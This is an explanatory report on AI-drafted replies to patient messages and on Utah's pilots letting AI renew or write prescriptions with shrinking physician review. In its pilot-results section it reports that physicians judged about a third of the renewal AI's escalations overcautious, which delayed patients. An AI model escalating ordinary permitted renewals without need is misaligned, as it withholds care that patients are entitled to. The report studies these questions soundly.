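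A label wouldn't have helped the mother spot the error. In *Doctor ChatGPT, Can You Help Me?*, physicians flagged some answers as potentially harmful, and patients rated those answers just as useful and empathetic as the others. The instructions for reaching a person would probably have helped her more, since she could have followed them if the child got worse. California could keep the exemption from the label requirement and still require those instructions on every AI-drafted message.

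Some hospitals disclose more than the law requires. According to *Should health systems disclose when they're using AI?* in Becker's Hospital Review, UC San Diego Health tells patients that part of a message "was generated automatically" and that a named physician "reviewed and edited" it. That notice is honest only if the physician edited the draft, since otherwise it overstates the human work behind the message.

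### What patients think of the replies

Patients tend to like AI-drafted replies, but like them less when they know AI wrote them. For *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,455 members of a patient advisory committee at Duke University's health system. Each read hypothetical exchanges about a prescription refill, a side effect or a scan showing possible cancer. The researchers varied who wrote the reply and who respondents were told wrote it.

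On a five-point scale, respondents rated AI's replies 0.30 points higher for satisfaction and 0.43 points higher for feeling cared for. Telling respondents that AI, rather than a clinician, had written the reply lowered satisfaction by 0.13 points. The difference was small, with 78 percent satisfied when told a computer wrote the reply and 82 percent when told a human did. Cavalier and colleagues argue that patients have a right to know the source of information about their care even if it makes them slightly less satisfied.

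The respondents were mostly well-educated volunteers judging replies to someone else's imagined problem, and physicians had checked the AI's replies for accuracy. The AI's replies were also generally longer and more detailed than the physicians', which may account for much of the preference. In a follow-up survey, the most popular of five disclosure wordings was "This message was written by Dr. T. with the support of automated tools", which a third of respondents ranked first. That wording would mislead patients if the doctor had done nothing but send the AI's draft.

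### Bad news and grief

No hospital appears to have published a rule against using AI to draft replies that involve bad news or grief. The drafting tool at Groningen had a category for test results and was available to oncologists, but they used drafts for only 21 percent of their replies, compared with 95 percent in neurology. Their reasons weren't recorded, but the tool used the same generic instructions for every specialty, so the drafts may have been a poor fit for oncologists' messages.

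The Duke survey gives little support for a ban, because the seriousness of the topic didn't change how respondents reacted to disclosure. But a vignette about a scan can't show how a patient feels when she learns that software wrote the message about her own cancer. In one simulation in Hu's review, AI replied to 50 real messages with a negative tone. Its replies were about three times as long as the clinicians' and could be useful starting points, but they could also inflame an emotional exchange.

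Condolences are the strongest case for excluding some messages from AI drafting, because they ought to come from a person, but few messages need them. A woman with terminal cancer who asks whether she can take an antacid needs a correct answer, and a draft may get it to her sooner. If her husband later writes to cancel her appointments because she has died, he should hear from someone who knew her. A new diagnosis of cancer calls for a conversation, which a better draft would not replace.

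Sorting messages by category would miss the husband's message, which looks like paperwork. A hospital would need software that searched every message for signs of death, grief or a serious new finding, and provided no draft reply when it found any. The hospital could make this filter very sensitive, because a false alarm would only mean that a clinician had to write the reply herself.

### Measures that might strengthen review

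Few safeguards have been tested, and none of the tests shows that fewer errors reach patients. The Stanford researchers had a second model check drafts for errors, using similar past messages and the replies clinicians had sent. In the 100 drafts, it identified 58 percent of the specific errors found in the physician review, and the review supported 44 percent of the errors it reported. Clinicians would therefore see many false alarms, and they might assume that a draft with no warnings is safe. The study didn't test how they would respond.

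Sharma and colleagues compared having surgeons edit the model's answers directly with having them tell the model what to change. The second method produced answers that were rated slightly less harmful, but each edited answer took 85 seconds instead of 50, and the model's revisions sometimes introduced new mistakes. The hospital in Groningen routinely blocks clinicians from sending drafts immediately, but it didn't compare error rates with and without the block.

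The other measures are proposals:

- *Highlighted passages.* Biro and Ratwani suggest marking critical parts of a draft, such as the names of medicines. This might have exposed the misspelling, but no highlight in the draft could point to a missing warning about ketoacidosis. Highlighting symptoms in the patient's own message might.
- *Required edits.* A rule that clinicians must change something would be easy to satisfy by deleting a sentence, and Biro's physicians often edited drafts without fixing the error.
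- *Time checks.* Hospitals already log how long clinicians spend on each message. A two-second approval is good evidence that nobody read the draft, but a long one may only mean that the phone rang.
- *Planted test errors.* A hospital could occasionally add an invented message with a faulty draft to a clinician's inbox and block the reply from going anywhere. This would take up some clinical time, but it is the only measure here that would tell the hospital its own value of *m*.
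- *Blocked topics.* A filter for grief could also withhold drafts for symptoms that might be an emergency and send those messages straight to a nurse.

Since the most dangerous drafts get the urgency wrong, a hospital could also have the clinician choose "today", "this week" or "no visit needed" before the draft appears. With one click, she would record her own judgment to compare with the draft. This is also untested, but researchers could test it in an afternoon with a simulation like Biro's in which half the physicians choose first.

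## Utah's trials of prescribing with less and less physician review

Hospitals that use AI-drafted replies still ask a clinician to check each one, even though clinicians miss many errors. Utah is testing AI prescribing in which physicians gradually stop checking the AI's work. The first company in its trials is the New York startup Doctronic, whose chatbot began handling prescription renewals at the turn of 2026. In the last phase of the plan, most renewals would go to the pharmacy without a physician seeing them, which would make the chatbot an autonomous system.

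### A promise not to enforce the law

State and federal laws allow only licensed professionals to prescribe. In 2024 Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and let it sign "regulatory mitigation agreements" with companies. In these agreements, the state promises not to enforce certain provisions against a named company for a set time, as long as the company keeps to agreed conditions. National Law Review notes two earlier agreements, one for a mental health app that schools can offer teenagers and one for software that helps diagnose dental conditions.

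Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets the terms for Doctronic's trial. Despite the word "draft", all the parties had signed it by 24 October 2025. The state's licensing division agrees not to act against Doctronic for unlicensed practice when its AI renews a prescription under the agreement. The agreement lasts 12 months and can be extended once by up to 12 more, but either the office or the company can end it at any time. Federal law still applies, and patients keep their right to sue.

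The licensing division also agrees not to discipline a clinician merely for being the named prescriber on an AI renewal, provided the clinician relied on the software and had no direct contact with the patient. The prescription can therefore name someone who did not make the decision and is not accountable to the division for it.

### What the chatbot may renew

Doctronic's chatbot can renew prescriptions for about 190 drugs, including common treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes, asthma and depression. A licensed clinician must have written the original prescription, and each renewal lasts 30, 60 or 90 days. The chatbot can't start a drug or change a treatment plan. A May memo from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) says the list of drugs excludes controlled substances, injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring.

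Suppose a man with diabetes has run out of metformin. He proves his identity and uploads a photograph of the bottle. The software checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national database of prescriptions, then asks what he takes the drug for, whether it is working, and whether he has had side effects. It also asks about his other medicines, allergies and recent changes in his health. If his answers fit the clinical guidelines, the AI approves the renewal, and the pharmacist sees that it came from an AI system. *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, in Becker's Hospital Review, gives the fee as $4.

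The system must escalate a case to a physician if the database shows a newer prescription with a different dose, the information conflicts, or the case is complex or outside the guidelines. The patient can ask for a physician at any point, and a pharmacist can refer a renewal to one. These rules cover most of the obvious dangers, but the agreement doesn't include the thresholds at which a case counts as too complex.

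### Three phases of review

The agreement reduces physician review in steps:

1. In Phase One, a physician reviews every renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. In Phase Two, the AI sends renewals for the next 1,000 patients by itself, and a physician reviews every one afterwards.
3. In Phase Three, physicians review 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month.

Becker's, citing Politico, reported that physicians review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine, but the signed agreement sets the threshold at 250 patients across the whole programme. The drug list has at least nine classes, so the reported rule would require at least 2,250 reviews in advance. The office's director can amend the plan in writing, so the state may have tightened the rule after signing.

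The agreement specifies how many patients each phase covers, but not how well the AI must perform. Doctronic has to measure how often the AI approves a request, how often physicians agree, and how often patients or pharmacists ask for a human, but no score on these measures triggers or blocks the next phase. In a letter to the state's medical board, the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) says only that Doctronic must demonstrate "consistent safety" before moving on.

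As with AMIE's 100 chats in Boston, the number of patients is also too small for a clean record to rule out rare harms. If reviewers saw no serious errors, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 1.2 percent after 250 patients and 0.24 percent after 1,250. If one renewal in 1,000 would do serious harm and each patient makes one request, the chance of no such case is 78 percent (0.999²⁵⁰) in the first 250 renewals and 29 percent in all 1,250. Phase One can therefore expose a common fault, such as misreading labels, but would probably miss a dangerous interaction that few patients are exposed to.

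Having a physician review prescriptions after they are issued is more reasonable for renewals than for most other prescribing. The patient has usually been taking the drug for months, so a physician who spots a problem two days later can still phone the patient before much has changed. That protection nearly disappears in Phase Three, when physicians review at most 10 percent of renewals.

### What the pilot has shown so far

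The state published its first detailed results in May 2026, based on about five months of requests. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases and escalated the other 28 percent. Physicians agreed with 91 percent of the renewal recommendations and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, before approving the rest. They agreed with 69 percent of the escalations and thought the others were overcautious.

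Overall, the physicians agreed with the AI in about 85 percent of cases. The overcautious escalations caused patients some delay but put nobody at risk. The other disagreements matter more because, without prior review, those renewals would go through. At the same rate, 1,000 automated renewals would include about 90 that a physician would have held back. A monthly check of 5 to 10 percent would cover roughly five to nine of those 90, after the pharmacy had received them. Most of the 90 would probably be harmless, since a physician may want a blood test without having found anything wrong.

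The 91 percent is also hard to judge without knowing how often two physicians would agree about the same requests. In *Regulatory Relief Process*, its guide for companies in the programme, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy asks for public reports that compare AI-human disagreement with disagreement between humans. The May figures, as TechTarget describes them, do not include this comparison.

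In October the Utah Investigative Journalism Project and the public radio station KUER published data that Doctronic had given the state. Azra Bihorac's article *Who renews your prescription?* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) summarises the data. The AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 refill requests from January to September, or about a quarter. The apparent drop from 72 percent in the May figures may reflect a difference in what was counted. A request could end because the drug isn't on the list, the photograph is unreadable or the patient gives up, and may never have reached the stage that the May figures measure.

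Doctronic supplied the October numbers, and the May numbers presumably come from its monthly reports to the state. The company publicly claims 97 percent agreement with human doctors and no adverse events. According to Nonalgorithmic, the state has only recently begun to review the results, using ten volunteer clinicians. In 13 of the renewals reviewed, there were safety concerns and both reviewing physicians disagreed with the AI. The number reviewed is not available, so nobody can calculate a rate. It would be a little over 2 percent if the reviewers had looked at everything the AI completed, and higher if they had looked at fewer.

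It isn't clear which phase the pilot has reached. About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page said the pilot was still in Phase One. In July, Associated Press' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported that physicians were reviewing every refill and that the company expected to move to full automation soon. The state appears not to have announced that change by December. With 2,317 requests, the programme has probably passed 250 patients, but the state may have kept prior review for longer. The original 12 months would have ended in October, but Nonalgorithmic still described the service as running in mid-November, so the state has presumably extended or replaced the agreement.

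In its guide, the state tells companies to publish their current phase every quarter, with the date of each change and the results that justified it. The current phase is the most important fact for a patient in this trial, because it determines whether a physician will see her request before the pharmacy does.

### The medical board asks for a suspension

Utah's Medical Licensing Board, which advises the state on physician licensing, learned about the pilot after it had started. On 20 April 2026, 11 of its 14 members signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that every refill requires a clinical decision, because someone has to check for side effects and new interactions, adjust the dose, and make sure the drug still works. Patients who keep refilling without that assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months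 or years.

The state refused the next day. It replied that a physician was already reviewing every renewal, so the pilot met the ordinary standard of care, and that several medical professionals had vetted it before launch. It invited the board to look at the data and comment on future proposals. KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026) quotes a blunter statement to the press, in which the department said the concerns seemed "rooted in misperceptions" and that the law hadn't required it to consult the board.

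The state's answer was a good reason not to stop Phase One, but it did little to address the board's objection. The board objected to renewing drugs without a clinician's assessment, which is the purpose of the later phases. The state's launch announcement had the same ambiguity. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) called Doctronic the first AI to "legally prescribe routine refills" and also quoted the senator behind the sandbox law saying that the partnership upheld the principle of "doctor, not device", but these descriptions can't both be true in Phase Three.

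The board's complaint did have some effect. In its May memo, the policy office proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, and adding conditions for others:

- For the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban and the antiplatelet drug clopidogrel, the chatbot would ask about bleeding, warning signs of a brain haemorrhage, interacting drugs and planned procedures before each refill. Any "yes" would go to a physician. The patient would also see a physician after about 90 days and twice a year after that, and would need current laboratory results on file.
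- For steroids such as prednisone, the AI could never renew a short tapering course by itself. Long-term users would see a physician at day 60 and then every three months.
- For chlorthalidone, a diuretic, the patient would need a recent blood test and a visit at day 90.

These conditions are much better than a general instruction to escalate complex cases, because anyone can check whether the company followed them.

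### First prescriptions for acne

On 5 October 2026 Utah announced three more pilots. Nolla Health's goes furthest, because its AI is allowed to write a first prescription. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) explains that a patient scans her face with an app and enters her medical history. The software grades her acne, chooses from eight creams and gels, and sends the prescription to a pharmacy. As with Doctronic, the prescription carries the name of a clinician who didn't write it.

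| | Doctronic | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI may do | Renew about 190 existing medicines | Write first prescriptions for eight acne creams and gels |
| Physician reviews before the prescription goes out | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| Physician reviews all prescriptions afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 400 patients, every week |
| Continuing checks | 5 to 10 percent a month | At least 10 percent a month |

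Two physicians must approve each prescription in the first stage, which lasts four weeks and covers at least 100 patients, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *AI Is Replacing Doctors Already*, which cites the agreement.

Nolla's AI has a harder task than renewing prescriptions but faces fewer reviews. A renewal relies on an earlier clinician's diagnosis, while Nolla's software has to determine whether a rash is acne or something that resembles it. The justification for fewer reviews is that the drugs' likely side effects are mild, mainly redness, dryness and peeling, and that pharmacies already sell some of the drugs without a prescription. Given those mild harms, 100 patients may be enough to start with, though the state would learn little from them about how often the software misses a more serious skin disease.

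August AI's pilot closely resembles Doctronic's. According to FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, it covers about 148 medicines for chronic conditions, starting with the lower-risk ones. Expect Fitness will use AI for pelvic floor physiotherapy. Its software turns a questionnaire into diagnosis codes and then drafts home exercises, which physical therapists review in the first phase, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). Both companies need regulators' written approval before they reduce human review.

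The state seems to have learned from the Doctronic dispute. Nolla met with the medical board before approval, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee its reviews. Outside evaluators will assess the products, and August AI's agreement includes clearer liability terms and better access to patients' records. These changes make it less likely that a company will be the only judge of its own results, but they don't by themselves show that the new conditions are strict enough.

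### The case for letting the AI renew

Many people in Utah find it hard to see a doctor. According to Doctronic's proposal, all but five of the state's counties have too few primary care physicians in at least part of the county. An estimate in the policy office's memo puts the share of adults in the state without a primary care provider at 22.1 percent. An executive at Intermountain Health told KPCW that he expects up to 40 percent of today's providers to retire by 2035 (*Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes*, 2026). The chatbot costs $4 and is available at midnight, while a first appointment with a doctor can take weeks or months to get.

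Running out of medicine is also dangerous. The memo cites an estimate that not taking medicines as prescribed is associated with about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States. The pilot could prevent at most some of these deaths, because people also stop taking drugs when they forget, can't afford them or dislike the side effects, and faster renewals don't help them much. The state said in the spring that it had no robust evidence of benefits yet, because it had planned to measure most of them in later phases.

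A better argument is that the human renewals the AI would replace often get little scrutiny. According to the policy office's memo, a clinician covering for a colleague often works through a queue of refill requests with little attention to recent tests or changes in each patient's health. Such nominal review was common before anyone used AI. Utah also lets pharmacists dispense an emergency refill of some drugs without the prescriber's approval. A chatbot that asks every patient about side effects and new medicines might well be more thorough than a physician who asks nothing.

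The memo concedes that this comparison is limited because national data on how closely clinicians review renewals are scarce, a pharmacist may know the customer, and missing information matters most in long-term illness, which Doctronic treats. The state could test the argument directly by sending a random sample of requests through both a clinic's usual queue and the AI. Independent physicians with access to the full records could then judge both decisions without knowing which one came from the AI.

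Doctronic's proposal cites a company study of 500 urgent care consultations in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2 percent of cases, although its leading diagnosis matched in only 81 percent. Urgent care mostly involves new complaints, so the study is weak evidence of how well the AI would decide whether a patient should stay on a drug he has taken for three years.

### What a renewal visit can find

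Physicians often use the end of a prescription as an occasion to see the patient. Alan Smith, the family doctor who chairs the medical board, told the Associated Press that when he sees people after six months, he often finds that their history or situation has changed. In Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm*, Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, gives the example of a patient who mentions a headache or a rash that the drug may or may not have caused. The visit can also reveal problems unrelated to the drug. Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) summarises a *JAMA Health Forum* commentary which warns that patients could lose this chance for preventive care.

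The chatbot can ask about symptoms such as a headache, but not about a problem the patient hasn't noticed. A man who takes metformin may feel well while his kidneys slowly fail, and his answers would give the software no reason to escalate. A physician with his laboratory results could see the change. According to a critique in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, quoted by Nonalgorithmic, "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see," and public documents don't show that the system can see such results.

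The policy office considered requiring Doctronic to get each patient's medical record or, failing that, to have the patient speak with a clinician. It recommended a weaker rule, under which the company would encourage patients to share their records or accept a free telehealth appointment, and would note their reasons if they refused. A strict rule would exclude some people who have no regular doctor, although they could still take the appointment. The office also argued that the drug list already leaves out the medicines for which records matter most. That argument is hard to reconcile with the office's demand, in the same memo, for laboratory results before the AI renews blood thinners or chlorthalidone. Levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone on the list, also needs blood tests for safe use.

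The agreement partly addresses this by limiting how many refills patients can have before they see a clinician in person or by telehealth. If the state set a separate limit for each drug, as it proposed for blood thinners and steroids, many patients could skip pointless visits without missing useful ones. The limit would need to be enforced across companies, because a patient who reaches it with Doctronic might otherwise turn to August AI.

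### Who answers for a bad renewal

When a physician wrongly renews a drug, the patient can complain to a licensing board or sue for malpractice. Doctronic has malpractice insurance that covers its AI, and the agreement leaves patients' legal remedies in place. But the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy found that, in its terms of service, the company declared that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", denied that any doctor-patient relationship existed, and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. At $4 a renewal, the cap would almost always be $200.

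The office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewal decisions. The *JAMA Internal Medicine* critique, published at the end of August, still described terms that deny the relationship, limit damages and force patients into individual arbitration, though it may describe the terms as they stood before any revision. The agreement also excuses Doctronic from telehealth providers' usual duty to keep medical records and make them available to patients. A patient who wanted to show that the AI had ignored her answer about bleeding might struggle to get the evidence, even though the company promised in its proposal to log every decision.

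Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of law and health policy, says in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that courts haven't worked out who is liable, mostly because nobody has asked them to. She considers most of the listed drugs low-risk and worries more about "scope creep", in which one approval leads quickly to much wider use. In nine months, Utah went from letting AI renew prescriptions to letting it write new ones. The state has also allowed another company, Legion Health, to renew some psychiatric drugs.

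A state can waive only its own laws, and the FDA could still treat Doctronic's chatbot as a medical device because it deals directly with patients. Some experts think the FDA should. Doctronic regards its AI as practising medicine, which states regulate, and its executives wouldn't tell the Associated Press whether they had sought the FDA's permission. According to Becker's, the FDA said in January that the matter was outside its purview. The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that by July the FDA had signalled that it didn't plan to intervene.

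As a result, judging whether the product is safe falls mostly to the state's small policy office. In July, five AI specialists oversaw the refill programme, none of them a doctor. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, doesn't oppose AI prescribing but wants AI to meet standards as rigorous as those for human doctors, who train and sit examinations for years before they get a licence. Utah collects most of its evidence after it has given the AI permission to prescribe.

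### China's opposite rule

China, by contrast, reserves online prescribing for doctors. Its National Health Commission's 2022 rules for online medical care require the doctor who sees the patient to write the prescription personally, and forbid using AI to generate prescriptions automatically. An AI system could not satisfy these rules by performing well in a pilot.

A ban of this kind is simple to state and protects patients from an untested system. It also gives a company no way to show that its software is safe enough to prescribe acne cream, and it doesn't prevent doctors from reviewing prescriptions in name only. If a doctor with a long queue enters the drug that the software suggests and signs the prescription, the patient has received little more review than she would in Utah's Phase Three.
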